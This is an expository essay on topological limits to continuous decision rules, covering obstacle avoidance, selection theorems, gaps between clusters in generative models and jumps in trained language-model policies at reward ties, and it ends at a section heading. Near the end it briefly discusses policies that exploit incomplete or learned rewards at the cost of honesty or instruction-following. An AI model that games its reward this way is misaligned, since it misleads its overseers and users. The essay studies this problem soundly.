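# Must a continuous rule for choosing acceptable AI actions fail somewhere?

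## Continuous rules, acceptable actions and the ways a rule can fail

A rule takes an input and returns an output, as when a robot's control program turns a sensor reading into a steering command or a voting procedure turns a list of ballots into a result. A rule is continuous if you can keep the change in its output as small as you like by keeping the change in its input small enough. Engineers value continuity in machines that act on measurements, because no measurement is exact. But topology, the branch of mathematics that studies which features of a shape survive stretching and bending, shows that for some problems every continuous rule fails at some input. Other problems have a continuous rule that never fails, and it may be very simple. Whether such a rule exists depends on the shapes of the spaces involved and on what else people require of the rule.

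The question matters for AI because neural networks are continuous functions. A sentence consists of separate symbols, but a language model converts each symbol into a list of real numbers and computes with those numbers. Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* that models such as Llama 3 and Mistral also implicitly represent whole sentences as functions of continuous time.

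### Choosing an action and combining preferences

A choice problem has an input space, the set of all situations that may arise, and an action space, the set of all possible actions. The actions permissible at an input x form the acceptable set A(x), which may change with x. A selection is a rule f that assigns each input x one action f(x) in A(x), so a rule that gives an unacceptable action at even one input is not a selection.

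*Learning Navigation from Multimodal Demonstrations with Geometric Candidate Modes* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a walking robot whose input includes a map of nearby obstacles and whose action is a heading and a distance. Several actions are often valid, since the robot can pass an obstacle on either side. For a chatbot, the input is a prompt and the action is a response.

Combining preferences is a different problem. A profile lists the preferences of n people, and an aggregation rule turns every profile into one collective preference. *Topological Social Choice* (Lauwers, 1999) surveys continuous rules that must also satisfy anonymity and unanimity. Anonymity means that the result does not change when people swap preferences. Unanimity means that if everyone has the same preference, that preference is the result. The economist Graciela Chichilnisky introduced topology into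 this field in 1980 and proved that on some preference spaces no rule meets all three conditions. *A Topological Condition for Aggregation on Weak Preference Domains* (2026) connects her theorem to rankings of finitely many alternatives.

AI developers face this problem when they train a model on human feedback. Annotators compare pairs of responses, and the developers fit a single scoring function to the comparisons. If the annotators disagree about what is desirable, the fitting collapses their judgments into one collective preference, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. It also hides how the disagreement was settled.

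Acceptability restricts the output at each input separately. Unanimity does too, because when everyone holds preference p, the only acceptable output is p. Anonymity instead relates the outputs at different inputs, since the profiles (p, q) and (q, p) must give the same result, whatever that result is. Listing a set of acceptable outputs for each input cannot express this condition, so aggregation needs separate treatment.

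### Continuity, steepness and shape

A rule f is continuous if, for every input x and every tolerance ε > 0, there is a distance δ > 0 such that every input closer to x than δ produces an output closer to f(x) than ε. This definition requires a way to measure closeness. Lauwers notes that if any two distinct inputs count as far apart, every rule is continuous.

A continuous rule's output can change arbitrarily fast as its input changes. A Lipschitz constant limits how fast. It is a number L such that the distance between two outputs is never more than L times the distance between the inputs. With L = 3, moving the input by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.3. A continuous rule can have an enormous Lipschitz constant or none at all. The square root, for example, is continuous from 0 upwards but has no Lipschitz constant there, because its slope grows without bound near 0.

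A space is connected if it is in one piece. An interval is connected, but a pair of separate points is not. A continuous rule always maps a connected space to a connected set of outputs, so if its inputs form an interval and its only possible outputs are two separate points, it must return the same point everywhere. The essay *Physical and Topological Limitations to Rational Choice* applies this to an agent that compares lotteries and reports "better", "worse" or "indifferent". Pairs of lotteries form a connected space, and the three reports are separate points, so if the agent's reports are continuous, it must give the same report for every pair. It must report indifference when it compares a lottery with itself, so it is indifferent between all lotteries.

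A space is contractible if it can shrink continuously to a point within itself. A disc is contractible because every point x can slide straight towards the centre c, reaching (1 − t)x + tc at time t. A circle is not, because the same slide leaves the circle immediately and any other way of shrinking it to a point within itself would tear it. Removing a single point from the circle leaves an arc, which is contractible.

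Farber's *Instabilities of Robot Motion* shows that a continuous rule for choosing routes between points in a space exists exactly when the space is contractible. Farber gives the example of a robot on an island that needs a route from any point A to any point B. On a convex island, it can walk in a straight line, and the route varies continuously with A and B. If the island has a lake in the middle, no continuous rule exists. If A stays fixed while B moves once around the lake, a continuous rule would make the route gain a full lap of the lake by the time B returns to its starting point. But A and B are then where they started, so the rule must also give the original route, which is a contradiction.

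### A vehicle and an obstacle

Suppose a vehicle must pass an obstacle. Let y be the vehicle's sideways position, measured from the obstacle's centre, when it draws level with the obstacle. The vehicle passes on the left if y is at most −1, passes on the right if y is at least +1, and crashes if y is in between. The input x is the obstacle's position across the road, from 0 at the right-hand kerb to 1 at the left-hand kerb. The vehicle must pass on the left at x = 0 and on the right at x = 1, because the obstacle leaves no room on the other side. For every x in between, it can pass on either side.

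A continuous rule f therefore starts at −1 or below and ends at +1 or above. By the intermediate value theorem, a continuous function on an interval takes every value between its values at the two ends. So f(x) = 0 for some x, and at that x the vehicle drives into the middle of the obstacle.

A continuous rule that goes from −1 to +1 crashes on a whole interval of inputs, not just at a single point. If the rule has Lipschitz constant L, that interval is at least 2/L long, so a steeper rule can make it shorter but can't eliminate it. The rule f(x) = 4x − 2 has L = 4 and crashes for every x between 0.25 and 0.75, which is half the range. A rule that stays at −1 up to x = 0.499 and then climbs steadily to +1 at x = 0.501 has L = 1000 and crashes on one five-hundredth of the range.

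Lamport (1984), in *Buridan's Principle*, makes the same argument about a driver heading for a tree. The argument depends only on continuity, not on any further assumption about how the driver decides.

If the left side instead stays open at every input, the rule "always pass left", or f(x) = −1, is continuous, with Lipschitz constant 0, and never fails. The acceptable set still has two separate pieces at most inputs, but the rule never has to move between them. The obstruction therefore comes from continuity together with requirements that force different answers at different inputs, when a connected range of inputs lies between them. Lamport considers fixed habits of this kind and finds them impossible in practice, since no driver will go to the right of a tree at the right-hand edge of the road. Other problems may have no input that rules out a fixed choice in this way.

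A trained system can hit the obstacle even when a continuous rule could avoid it. Behaviour cloning trains a network to copy demonstrated actions by minimising the squared error, so the network's best prediction is the average of the demonstrations. Peng and colleagues point out that the average of a left and a right detour leads into the obstacle. This failure comes from the training objective rather than topology, since the rule "always pass left" may still be available.

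Averaging acceptable actions gives another acceptable action when the acceptable set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Selection theorems build on this fact, as does *Topological Obstructions to the Existence of Control Barrier Functions* (de Sa and Ames, 2026), which studies controllers that must keep a system inside a safe region. For a broad class of systems, an average of safe commands is also safe. A smooth safe controller exists if every state allows some command that meets the safety condition with room to spare. If commands in some states can meet the condition only exactly, there may be no continuous safe controller.

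### Conflicts hidden in the shape of a space

The conflict can also come from how the inputs connect, even when no single input looks like a kerb. Suppose a controller must bring a turntable to heading 0 from every starting position and hold it there. On either side of 0, the table must turn back towards 0, so the turning commands on the two sides have opposite signs. Between those two positions the long way round, a continuous command must therefore be zero somewhere, and a turntable that starts there stays there. Always turning clockwise is also a continuous rule, but it does not stop the table at 0.

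Tariq, Barreau and Akhtar (2026), in *Learning Maximal Lyapunov Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Controllers*, prove a general version for rotations in two and three dimensions. If a trained continuous policy holds its goal stably, there is a second orientation at which it comes to rest, so it cannot reach the goal from every start. More training cannot remove that second orientation. A designer can only find out which starts lead to the goal, and most of the paper is about estimating that region. *Stability and stabilization* illustrates the same difficulty with a dog that wants to reach a cat from anywhere around an obstacle. The dog's choice between left and right has to be discontinuous somewhere.

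A continuous rule can also fail when the acceptable set is in one piece. Lamport describes an aeroplane that must pass a balloon and may go over, under or to either side. The safe positions form a plane with a hole in it, which is connected but not contractible. Suppose an aeroplane starting far enough to the east passes east of the balloon, and likewise for west, above and below. Starting positions along a large enough rectangle then lead to passing positions that form a closed loop around the balloon. As the rectangle shrinks to a point, continuity forces the loop to shrink to a point too, so it must sweep across the balloon. Some starting positions inside the rectangle therefore lead to a collision.

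### Three forms of failure

When a problem rules out a perfect continuous rule, a designer can accept a rule that jumps, returns an unacceptable action somewhere, or gives up another requirement.

A rule that sends the vehicle left when x is below 0.5 and right otherwise has a jump, but all its outputs are acceptable. If the vehicle decides only once, misreading an x near 0.5 does no harm, because both sides are open there. The jump can become dangerous when the vehicle decides repeatedly. In *Hysteresis-Based RL*, de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw (2022) trained a simulated vehicle, which learned to steer left from one half of the road and right from the other. They then added measurement noise of magnitude 0.1. Vehicles starting 0.15 to either side of the centre line got past the obstacle, but one starting on the line crashed. Near the line, noise can keep changing which side the vehicle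 appears to be on, so its left and right turns cancel out.

Jumps can also make a model more capable. According to *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025), a transformer (the usual design for language models) that meets certain conditions, including continuity, either remains uncertain or fails to learn some very simple sequences. Chiang and Cholak used a discontinuous normalisation step to get a transformer to compute, with arbitrarily high certainty, whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones.

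If a designer keeps continuity and every other demand, the rule produces an unacceptable action at some input, like the vehicle's crash or the turntable's dead spot. How much this matters depends on how often such inputs occur. Lamport thinks a driver is very unlikely to be caught this way at a railway crossing, but adds that nobody knows whether that means once in an eon or once a year.

The remaining option is to relax another requirement, such as the deadline or a definite answer for each input. Without a deadline, Lamport's driver can slow down, and if necessary stop, depending on how close the car will come to the tree. The driver then never hits the tree, but the car may stand in front of it for an arbitrarily long time. If a rule doesn't have to give a definite answer, it can return a probability of going left and let chance decide.

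When a rule aggregates people's preferences, the requirement it fails may be equal treatment. Lauwers gives examples in which each preference is a point on a circle, which can be pictured as the compass direction a person wants to travel in. A rule that always returns north is continuous and anonymous (it treats everyone equally), but it returns north even when everyone wants to go south. Averaging the angles is anonymous and respects unanimous preferences, but it is not continuous. Two people who want 1 and 3 degrees get 2 degrees, but if the second person's preference shifts by 4 degrees, from 3 to 359, the result jumps to 180.

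A third rule, for two people, is continuous and unanimous. The first person's wish is an arrow p and the second person's is an arrow q, both of length 1, and d is the distance between their tips. The result points in the direction of d·p + (2 − d)·q. When the two people agree, d is 0 and the result is their common wish. When they want opposite directions, d is 2, so q drops out and the result is the first person's wish. Swapping their wishes in this case reverses the result.

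## When acceptable actions can be chosen continuously

In 1956 Ernest Michael proved that a continuous selection exists whenever each set A(x) of acceptable actions is non-empty, closed and convex, and the sets vary lower hemicontinuously with the input. A set is closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its points, so an interval that includes both its ends is closed. Lower hemicontinuity means that no acceptable action vanishes abruptly. If action a is acceptable at x, then for every ε > 0, all inputs close enough to x must have an acceptable action within ε of a.

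The theorem also requires the input space to be paracompact and the actions to lie in a Banach space, as *Continuous selections of multivalued mappings* (Repovš, 2014) states. A Banach space is a vector space with a measure of length and no missing limits, such as the space of all lists of n real numbers. Every space with a measure of distance is paracompact, so sensor readings and the lists of numbers inside a neural network qualify. *Continuous Selections, Function Spaces and Partitions of Unity* (2026) recounts a converse that Michael also proved. If, for every Banach space of actions, every family of sets that meets the four conditions has a continuous selection, then the input space must be paracompact.

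Upper hemicontinuity is a separate condition that Michael's theorem doesn't require. It means that if a sequence of inputs approaches x, and actions acceptable at those inputs approach a, then a is also acceptable at x.

### A moving interval of safe speeds

Suppose a car must choose a speed on a road whose bends get sharper as x goes from 0 to 1. Traffic behind the car makes any speed below 40 − 20x km/h dangerous, and the bends make any speed above 100 − 60x km/h dangerous. The acceptable set is the interval between these two speeds, which runs from 40 to 100 km/h on the straight and from 20 to 40 km/h in the sharpest bend. The midpoint, 70 − 40x, is always acceptable, and it varies continuously because both ends of the interval do.

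The midpoint rule can be discontinuous when one end of the interval jumps. Let x now be the car's position relative to a road sign at x = 0. Speeds from 40 to 60 are legal up to and including the sign, and speeds from 40 to 80 are legal beyond it, so the midpoint jumps from 50 to 60. These sets are still lower hemicontinuous, because every speed legal at the sign stays legal just past it. Michael's theorem therefore guarantees a continuous selection, such as driving at 50 throughout. The sets are not upper hemicontinuous, because 80 is legal at points arbitrarily close beyond the sign but not at the sign itself.

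### Building a selection from averages

The proof constructs a sequence of continuous rules that come closer and closer to being acceptable. The first step uses a tolerance of 1/2. For each action y, let U(y) be the set of inputs that have an acceptable action less than 1/2 away from y. Lower hemicontinuity makes U(y) open, meaning that if it contains an input, it also contains all inputs close enough to that one. Michael and Pixley (1980), in *A Unified Theorem on Continuous Selections*, define lower hemicontinuity by this property, with any open set of actions in place of the actions less than 1/2 away from y. Every input has an acceptable action, so every input lies in at least one U(y).

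Paracompactness then supplies a partition of unity. This is a family of continuous weights p₁(x), p₂(x) and so on, none of them negative, that add up to 1 at every input. (The family may be larger than a sequence, but only finitely many weights are positive near any one input.) Each weight pᵢ comes with an action yᵢ and is zero outside U(yᵢ). The first rule is the weighted average

f₁(x) = p₁(x)y₁ + p₂(x)y₂ + …

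The function f₁ is continuous because the weights are. At a given x, every yᵢ with a positive weight is within 1/2 of some acceptable action aᵢ. Because A(x) is convex, the average of these aᵢ with the same weights is also acceptable, and f₁(x) is within 1/2 of that average.

To improve on f₁, we keep only the acceptable actions less than 1/2 away from f₁(x). The remaining sets are non-empty, convex and lower hemicontinuous, so the same construction with tolerance 1/4 gives a second continuous rule f₂. Its output is within 1/4 of an acceptable action and within 3/4 of f₁(x). The next rule is within 1/8 of an acceptable action and within 3/8 of f₂(x), and so on. Because these bounds halve each time, the rules converge at the same rate everywhere, so their limit f is continuous. The distance from f(x) to A(x) is zero, and since A(x) is closed, f(x) belongs to it. *Michael's selection theorem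 and applications to the Maréchal topology* (2024) gives the proof in this form, with the remark that limits need to exist only within the set from which the actions come.

The proof uses closedness only in its last step, and a selection can exist without it. For example, an interval without its endpoints still has a midpoint. Losing lower hemicontinuity or convexity can be more serious.

### An action that vanishes abruptly

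Let the acceptable set be {−1} for every x below 0, the whole interval [−1, 1] at x = 0, and {1} for every x above 0. These sets are non-empty, closed and convex, and the map from x to its acceptable set is upper hemicontinuous. It is not lower hemicontinuous, because the action 0 is acceptable at x = 0 but the only acceptable action at every other input is at distance 1 from it. Any selection must return −1 to the left of 0 and 1 to the right, so it is discontinuous at 0 whatever value it takes there.

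Sets of optimal actions often look like this at a tie. If an agent picks a number a between −1 and 1 to maximize a·x, its optimal sets are the ones above.

The reverse pattern does not rule out a continuous rule. Suppose only the action 0 is acceptable at x = 0, and every action in [−1, 1] is acceptable at all other inputs. The sets of acceptable actions are lower hemicontinuous, and "always return 0" is a continuous selection. New actions may become acceptable suddenly as the input moves away from a point, as long as the old ones do not disappear.

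### Two square roots, and one full turn

The example of a vehicle that must pass an obstacle on the left at one kerb and on the right at the other meets every condition except convexity. Its acceptable sets are closed and non-empty, and no acceptable position vanishes abruptly, but when both sides are open the set has a gap in the middle. Michael and Pixley proved that a continuous selection still exists if the inputs at which convexity fails form a set of dimension zero, which on a line could be a single point or all the rational numbers. Their theorem does not cover this example because both sides are open on a whole interval of inputs.

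With square roots, as with the turntable, the conflict comes from how the inputs connect. Squaring a complex number on the unit circle doubles its angle, so the point at angle θ has square roots at θ/2 and θ/2 + 180°. The same choice arises when a robot gripper has to line up with a plain rod. If the rod lies at angle φ, the gripper can point along φ or φ + 180°. The rod looks the same after half a turn, so θ = 2φ describes its orientation completely.

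Both roots move smoothly as θ changes, so a rule can follow one of them continuously on any arc shorter than the full circle. No continuous rule can do this on the whole circle. Suppose a rule picks the root at 0° when θ = 0. As θ grows, the rule has to stay with the root at θ/2, because the other root is always on the opposite side of the circle, at distance 2, and a continuous rule cannot jump. When θ reaches 360°, the rule picks the root at 180°. But 360° and 0° are the same input, for which the rule picked 0°. Starting with the other root leads to the same contradiction. A rule that returns each root with probability one half avoids the contradiction, but it does not select a root.

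A shorter proof uses degree. The degree of a continuous map from a circle to itself is the net number of times the output goes round while the input goes round once. If a continuous f selects a square root at every input, squaring f(θ) gives back the input, so the squared map has degree 1. Squaring also doubles the degree of f, so f would have degree 1/2. Degree is always a whole number, so no such f exists.

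### Headings on a sphere

Suppose a ship on a planet without land must always sail at speed 1, and a rule assigns it a heading at each position. The acceptable set at position p is the circle of all arrows of length 1 that are tangent to the sphere at p. This circle is in one piece and varies smoothly with p, but it is not convex. The rule "always sail east" fails only at the two poles, where no direction is east. By the hairy ball theorem, every continuous rule must fail somewhere.

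To prove it, suppose v(p) were a continuous choice of heading. From each point p, travel along a great circle in the direction v(p) until you reach the opposite point, −p. After a fraction t of the journey you are at

cos(180°·t)·p + sin(180°·t)·v(p).

As t goes from 0 to 1, this formula continuously deforms the map that leaves every point where it is into the map that sends every point to its opposite. The degree of a map from a sphere to itself is the net number of times it wraps the sphere around itself, with mirror-reversed layers counting as negative. A continuous deformation cannot change the degree. The first map has degree 1. The second has degree −1, because it reverses the sign of all three coordinates and each reversal is a reflection, which multiplies the degree by −1. Since the two degrees differ, no such v exists.

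The argument does not apply to a circle, where the opposite-point map reverses only two coordinates and so has degree 1, which is consistent with the existence of v. For example, "always move clockwise" is a continuous choice on a circle.

If the ship may also slow down or stop, the acceptable set at p becomes a disc, which is convex, so Michael's theorem guarantees a continuous selection. One such selection keeps the ship still everywhere. Every other continuous selection also stops the ship somewhere. If the velocity were never zero, dividing it by its length would give a continuous heading at speed 1, which is impossible.

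### Trading width against slope

When no continuous selection exists, a continuous rule may still come close to one. For the sets that switch from {−1} to {1} at x = 0, one such rule rises in a straight line from −1 at x = −w/2 to 1 at x = w/2. This ramp has width w and slope 2/w, so, as with the vehicle, a narrower ramp has to be steeper. The rule's output is unacceptable at every input inside the ramp except 0. The table shows how narrowing the ramp makes unacceptable outputs less likely but increases the slope, assuming all inputs between −1 and 1 are equally likely.

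| Width w | Slope 2/w | Share of inputs inside the ramp |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 5% |
| 0.01 | 200 | 0.5% |
| 0.001 | 2,000 | 0.05% |

At a slope of 2,000, an error of 0.001 in measuring x can move the output all the way from −1 to 1.

The ramp is an approximate selection because it always returns an action that is acceptable at some input within w/2 of the actual one. Inside the ramp, that input is x = 0. If the acceptable sets are non-empty, convex and upper hemicontinuous, and the actions stay within a bounded region of finite-dimensional space, continuous rules of this kind exist for every positive tolerance. It is harder to keep the output close to an action that is acceptable at the actual input. Just to the left of 0 the only acceptable action is −1, and just to the right it is 1, so on at least one side a continuous rule must come arbitrarily close to being wrong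 by at least 1.

For the square roots, neither kind of approximation can be made arbitrarily accurate. Suppose a continuous rule can return any point in the plane, and measure how far its output lies in the direction of the root at angle θ/2. Over a full turn of θ, the output returns to its starting value but that root ends up pointing the opposite way, so the measurement changes sign and must be zero for some θ. At that θ the output is either at right angles to both roots or at the centre of the circle, so it is at least 1 away from each root. The rule that always returns the centre is exactly 1 away from both roots at every input, so it has the best worst case a continuous rule can achieve.

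A rule can still follow a root for most of the circle and return quickly to its starting heading over the rest. If it returns from 175° to 0° over the last 10 degrees of θ, its heading turns 17.5 degrees for each degree of θ. If it uses only the last degree, its heading must turn 179.5 degrees within that degree.

### Samples between clusters

Researchers have measured this trade-off in generative models. A generator turns random numbers into a sample, such as an image or a path for a robot. The random numbers usually come from a normal distribution, which covers a connected space, so a continuous generator has a connected set of outputs. If the training data fall into separate clusters and the generator reproduces more than one of them, some of its outputs must lie between clusters. A generator could avoid this by producing samples from only one cluster, just as a vehicle can avoid an obstacle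 by always passing left, but developers usually want all the clusters.

Many clusters have no sharp edges, and the main obstacle is then how steep the generator must be. For example, an equal mixture of two normal distributions, centred on −1 and 1 and each with a standard deviation of 0.1, has overlapping tails, so a continuous generator can in principle reproduce it exactly from a standard normal number. But at 0 the standard normal density is about 0.4 and the mixture's density is about 8 × 10⁻²², so the generator has to stretch the space there by a factor of about 5 × 10²⁰. A generator with a gentler slope puts too many samples in the gap between the clusters.

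*Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?* (Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues, 2022) proved a general bound of this kind. A generator with a small Lipschitz constant cannot closely match widely separated clusters. Developers often limit the Lipschitz constant to keep training stable, which reduces accuracy. In the paper's experiments, diffusion models did not have this limitation. These models start from noise and remove it in many small steps, and the factors by which the steps stretch distances multiply. If each of 100 steps stretches distances by a factor of 1.5, the whole chain can stretch them by about 4 × 10¹⁷.

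Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) showed in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* that diffusion models still produce samples in the gaps. They trained a model on 50,000 numbers from three normal distributions, centred on 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. They then drew 100 million samples from the model, and some fell between the clusters, where there were no training data. They call this mode interpolation, where "mode" means a cluster. It became rarer with more training data and more denoising steps. When they moved the third centre from 3 to 4, fewer samples fell into the wider gap.

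At each step, a diffusion model relies on an estimate of the score, which is the direction in which the data become more probable and how quickly they do. The true score changes very sharply between two clusters, but the network had learned a smoothed version, and this caused the samples in the gaps. When Aithal and colleagues used the true score instead, they saw no samples there. So the number of bad samples in this experiment depended on how well a network could fit a very steep function, and was not fixed by topology.

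The same team trained a model on simple images with three columns, one each for a triangle, a square and a pentagon. About 5% of the generated images contained the same shape twice, which no training image did. A model trained on 5,000 photographs of hands produced hands with extra or missing fingers. The evidence that interpolation caused the errors is weaker for the hands, because nobody knows the true score for photographs, so the decisive test can't be repeated.

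Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, varied the smoothness of the learned score. Penalizing large network weights or using a smaller training set made the score smoother and put more samples in the gaps. They then added a training term that rewards a steeper score. With three clusters of numbers, samples outside the clusters fell from about 52 to 27 per million. On a grid of 25 clusters in the plane, the share fell only from 1.18% to 1.08%. In images of simple shapes the failure rate fell from 29.5% to 3.0%, and in images of chessboards the share of illegal positions fell from 71% to 56%. In images of hands, they report that the failure rate fell from 11.0% to 5.0% in one comparison and from 23.3% to 5.2% in another. When the term was too strong, it overpowered the main training objective and failures rose again. *Laplacian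 Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (2025) also attributes hallucination to an over-smoothed score and proposes correcting it with the score's second derivative.

A one-step generator cannot build up its slope gradually, but its map can jump. In *Morphological Flow Matching*, Fall, Diop and Daoudi (2026) tested one-step generators on eight clusters arranged in a circle. They scored each generator by the distance between its samples and real data. Two fresh sets of real data score 0.067 on this measure. Three methods with continuous one-step maps scored 0.161, 0.100 and 0.082 and left visible bridges of points between the clusters. A method whose map can jump scored 0.070, with only a few stray points in the gaps. Standard flow matching, which moves noise towards the data along a learned velocity, scored 1.767 in one step and 0.074 in a hundred steps.

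Jumps mattered less for photographs. In one step on a standard set of small images, the method that can jump had an error score of 31.3, compared with 231.5 and 350.6 for two methods designed for many steps. But Fall and colleagues note that MeanFlow, a one-step method with a continuous map and a training recipe made for images, scores 2.8.

Tsimpos, Sharp and Marzouk (2026), in *One-Shot Generative Flows*, found a related limit for flows that carry every point along a straight line at constant speed, so that a single step follows the path exactly. They build the flow by pairing noise with data at random. Such a flow exists between any two normal distributions, and they give a formula for it. It does not exist if the data contain clusters that are far enough apart. Their proof requires the velocity to have a finite Lipschitz constant. Without that requirement, a trivial construction sends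 all points to the origin and then spreads them out again, but no computer could follow its velocity through the collapse.

A developer can also change the input or output space. *Compositional Discrete Latent Code for High Fidelity, Productive Diffusion Models* (2025) compares diffusion models on grids of 9 to 900 clusters. The fit got worse as the number of clusters grew, but a model that also received the index of its target cluster fitted well even with 900. The index splits the input space into separate pieces, and a continuous map can send separate pieces to separate clusters. *Making Reconstruction FID Predictive of Diffusion Generation FID* (2026) instead recommends joining the clusters, by encoding the images so that points between clusters represent plausible images.

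For robots, the samples are actions. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, proved a version of the trade-off between width and slope for policies that turn normally distributed noise into an action. Let L be the policy's Lipschitz constant with respect to the noise, and B the probability that its action lies outside every cluster of valid actions. Let Δ be the smallest distance between two clusters, and N the number of clusters that the policy chooses with probability above τ each. Then

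L·B ≥ (N − 1)·(Δ/2)·φ(z),

where φ is the standard normal density and z is the value that a standard normal number stays below with probability τ. If two clusters are 2 apart and the policy chooses each more than a quarter of the time, the right-hand side is about 0.32. With L = 20, at least 1.6% of the actions are then invalid. With L = 200, the minimum is 0.16%.

Datres and colleagues also trained policies on four simulated navigation tasks, in which a robot plans a 60-step path from one picture. The table shows the results for a flow-matching policy. They found the policy's slope and the invalid share by moving gradually from noise that produces one route to noise that produces another.

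| Task | Valid routes | Slope divided by Δ | Invalid share between routes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2 | 7.9 | negligible | 1.00 |
| Sequential | 4 | 17.7 | negligible | 0.99 |
| Radial | 16 | 2.63 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Corridor | 16 | 1.67 | 0.55 | 0.41 |

The steeper policies did far better, as expected from the inequality. They also had far fewer routes to learn, so the experiment can't separate the effect of slope from that of task difficulty. A policy trained to predict the average demonstration failed every time on all four tasks.

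Such conflicts may be rare in the data that researchers commonly use. Datres and colleagues estimated the number of distinct valid actions per situation in five standard simulation benchmarks and found averages between 1.0 and 1.2. Policies that predict an average action did about as well on these benchmarks as other policies. But on a real surgical robot that could grasp a piece of tissue in two ways, the averaging policy never succeeded, while a policy that had learned only one of the two grasps succeeded 85% of the time.

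## Tied actions and jumps in trained policies

In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's outputs with a reward function and train the model to earn high scores. Acceptable actions can then be defined as the optimal ones, meaning those with the highest expected reward. The rule's input is now the reward function itself, rather than an obstacle's position or a prompt, and its output is a policy, which specifies what the model does in every situation. If this rule jumps, two models trained on almost the same reward can behave very differently, even if each responds smoothly to changes in its prompt.

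Xu (2025) analyses this rule for language models in *The Policy Cliff*. The state s is the text so far, and the action a is the next token (a word or part of a word). Each step earns a reward R(s, a), and a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is the discount factor and 0 ≤ γ < 1. The optimal value Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward from taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards. The optimal actions at s are those with the highest Q.

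### Values change gradually, but optimal actions can vanish

Suppose two reward functions differ by at most ε at every state and action. With discount factor γ, the total discounted rewards a fixed policy earns under them differ by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ). Because this holds for every policy, the optimal values also differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, changing rewards by at most 0.001 changes optimal values by at most 0.01.

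The set of optimal actions is less stable. Xu applies Berge's maximum theorem, which says that if values vary continuously and the available actions form a compact set (as any finite set does), the set of optimal actions is never empty and is upper hemicontinuous. A tiny change in reward therefore cannot make a clearly inferior action optimal. But it can break a tie between two optimal actions, and the slightly worse one then drops out of the set. Lower hemicontinuity, which Michael's selection theorem requires, fails at such a tie.

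Xu proves that the policy is continuous at R if the optimal action is unique for all reward functions near R. With finitely many actions, the choice at each state then stays the same under small enough changes in reward. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) calls the best action's lead over the runner-up the action gap, and proves that the optimal policy can change only at states where this gap is small. Xu's bound limits the change in each of the two values to ε/(1 − γ), so the best action stays best if the gap exceeds 2ε/(1 − γ). In the example with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, this threshold is 0.02.

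A deterministic rule that picks a token for each reward function must jump somewhere. Reward functions form a connected space and tokens are separate points, so a continuous rule would have to pick the same token for every reward function, but different reward functions require different tokens.

### The perturbation proof

Xu proves that the jumps occur at ties, no matter how the rule breaks them. Suppose finitely many actions tie for best at state s₀ under the reward R₀, and the rule picks a₁ although a₂ is equally good. Raising the reward for a₂ directly could also change the values of other actions, for example if they lead back to s₀ later. The proof avoids this by changing the values first and then finding a reward function that produces the new values.

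1. Let Q₀ be the optimal values under R₀. Add ε to the value of a₂ at s₀ and leave all other values alone. (If states or actions form a continuum, the addition has to fade out smoothly around that point, but it stays zero at the other tied actions.) Call the result Q_ε.
2. Define a new reward R_ε(s, a) as Q_ε(s, a) minus γ times the expected highest value of Q_ε at the next state. With this reward, Q_ε satisfies the Bellman equation, which says that an action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of acting optimally from the next state. The equation has only one solution for each reward function, so Q_ε must be the optimal values under R_ε.
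3. The first term in that definition has changed by at most ε and the second by at most γε. R_ε therefore differs from R₀ by at most (1 + γ)ε, and approaches R₀ as ε shrinks to zero.
4. Under R_ε, a₂ beats the actions it used to tie with by ε, and it still beats all the others. Every optimal policy must therefore choose a₂ at s₀, however small ε is. At R₀ itself the rule chooses a₁, so it jumps.

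A rule that picks a₂ at the tie fails in the same way, because the proof can favour a₁ instead.

Drawing one of the tied actions at random doesn't remove the jump. If m actions tie, a uniform draw gives each of them probability 1/m. Under R_ε, a₂ has probability 1 and the others have probability 0. Xu measures the change by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. The probability of a₂ rises by (m − 1)/m, and the other m − 1 probabilities each fall by 1/m, so the distance is

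½ · [(m − 1)/m + (m − 1) · 1/m] = (m − 1)/m.

If a policy gives m tied actions equal probability, a tiny bonus for one of them moves the distribution by (m − 1)/m, which is 0.5 for two actions and 0.9 for ten. Unequal probabilities make the worst case larger, because at least one tied action then has probability less than 1/m, and a tiny bonus for that action moves the distribution by more than (m − 1)/m.

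### A formatting bonus of 0.001

Suppose a model can answer a question correctly in plain text or in JSON, a structured data format, and both answers earn a reward of 1. Any mixture of the two is optimal. If the developers add a bonus of 0.001 for JSON, the only optimal policy is to always use JSON, and if they deduct 0.001 for JSON, it is to always use plain text. The best achievable reward rises to 1.001 with the bonus and stays at 1 with the deduction, but the sign of this small adjustment determines the format of every answer.

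Xu notes that developers can use this effect deliberately to break ties in favour of the behaviour they want. Ties are also common when the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, because many lines of reasoning lead to the same correct answer.

Switching to JSON does not lower the model's score under the original reward. More generally, a policy that is optimal for a reward within ε of the original has an expected return at most 2ε/(1 − γ) below the best possible under the original. The jump matters when tied answers differ in something the reward leaves out, such as whether the reasoning is honest or whether the model followed the user's instructions. Xu proves separately that a policy can be optimal for such an incomplete reward but suboptimal for the complete one.

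The guarantee also depends on the two rewards being close everywhere. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues) studies reward models that are accurate on average over the training data. A policy optimised against such a model can still do badly under the true reward, because training may move the policy towards outputs that were rare in the data.

### Penalties for leaving the starting model

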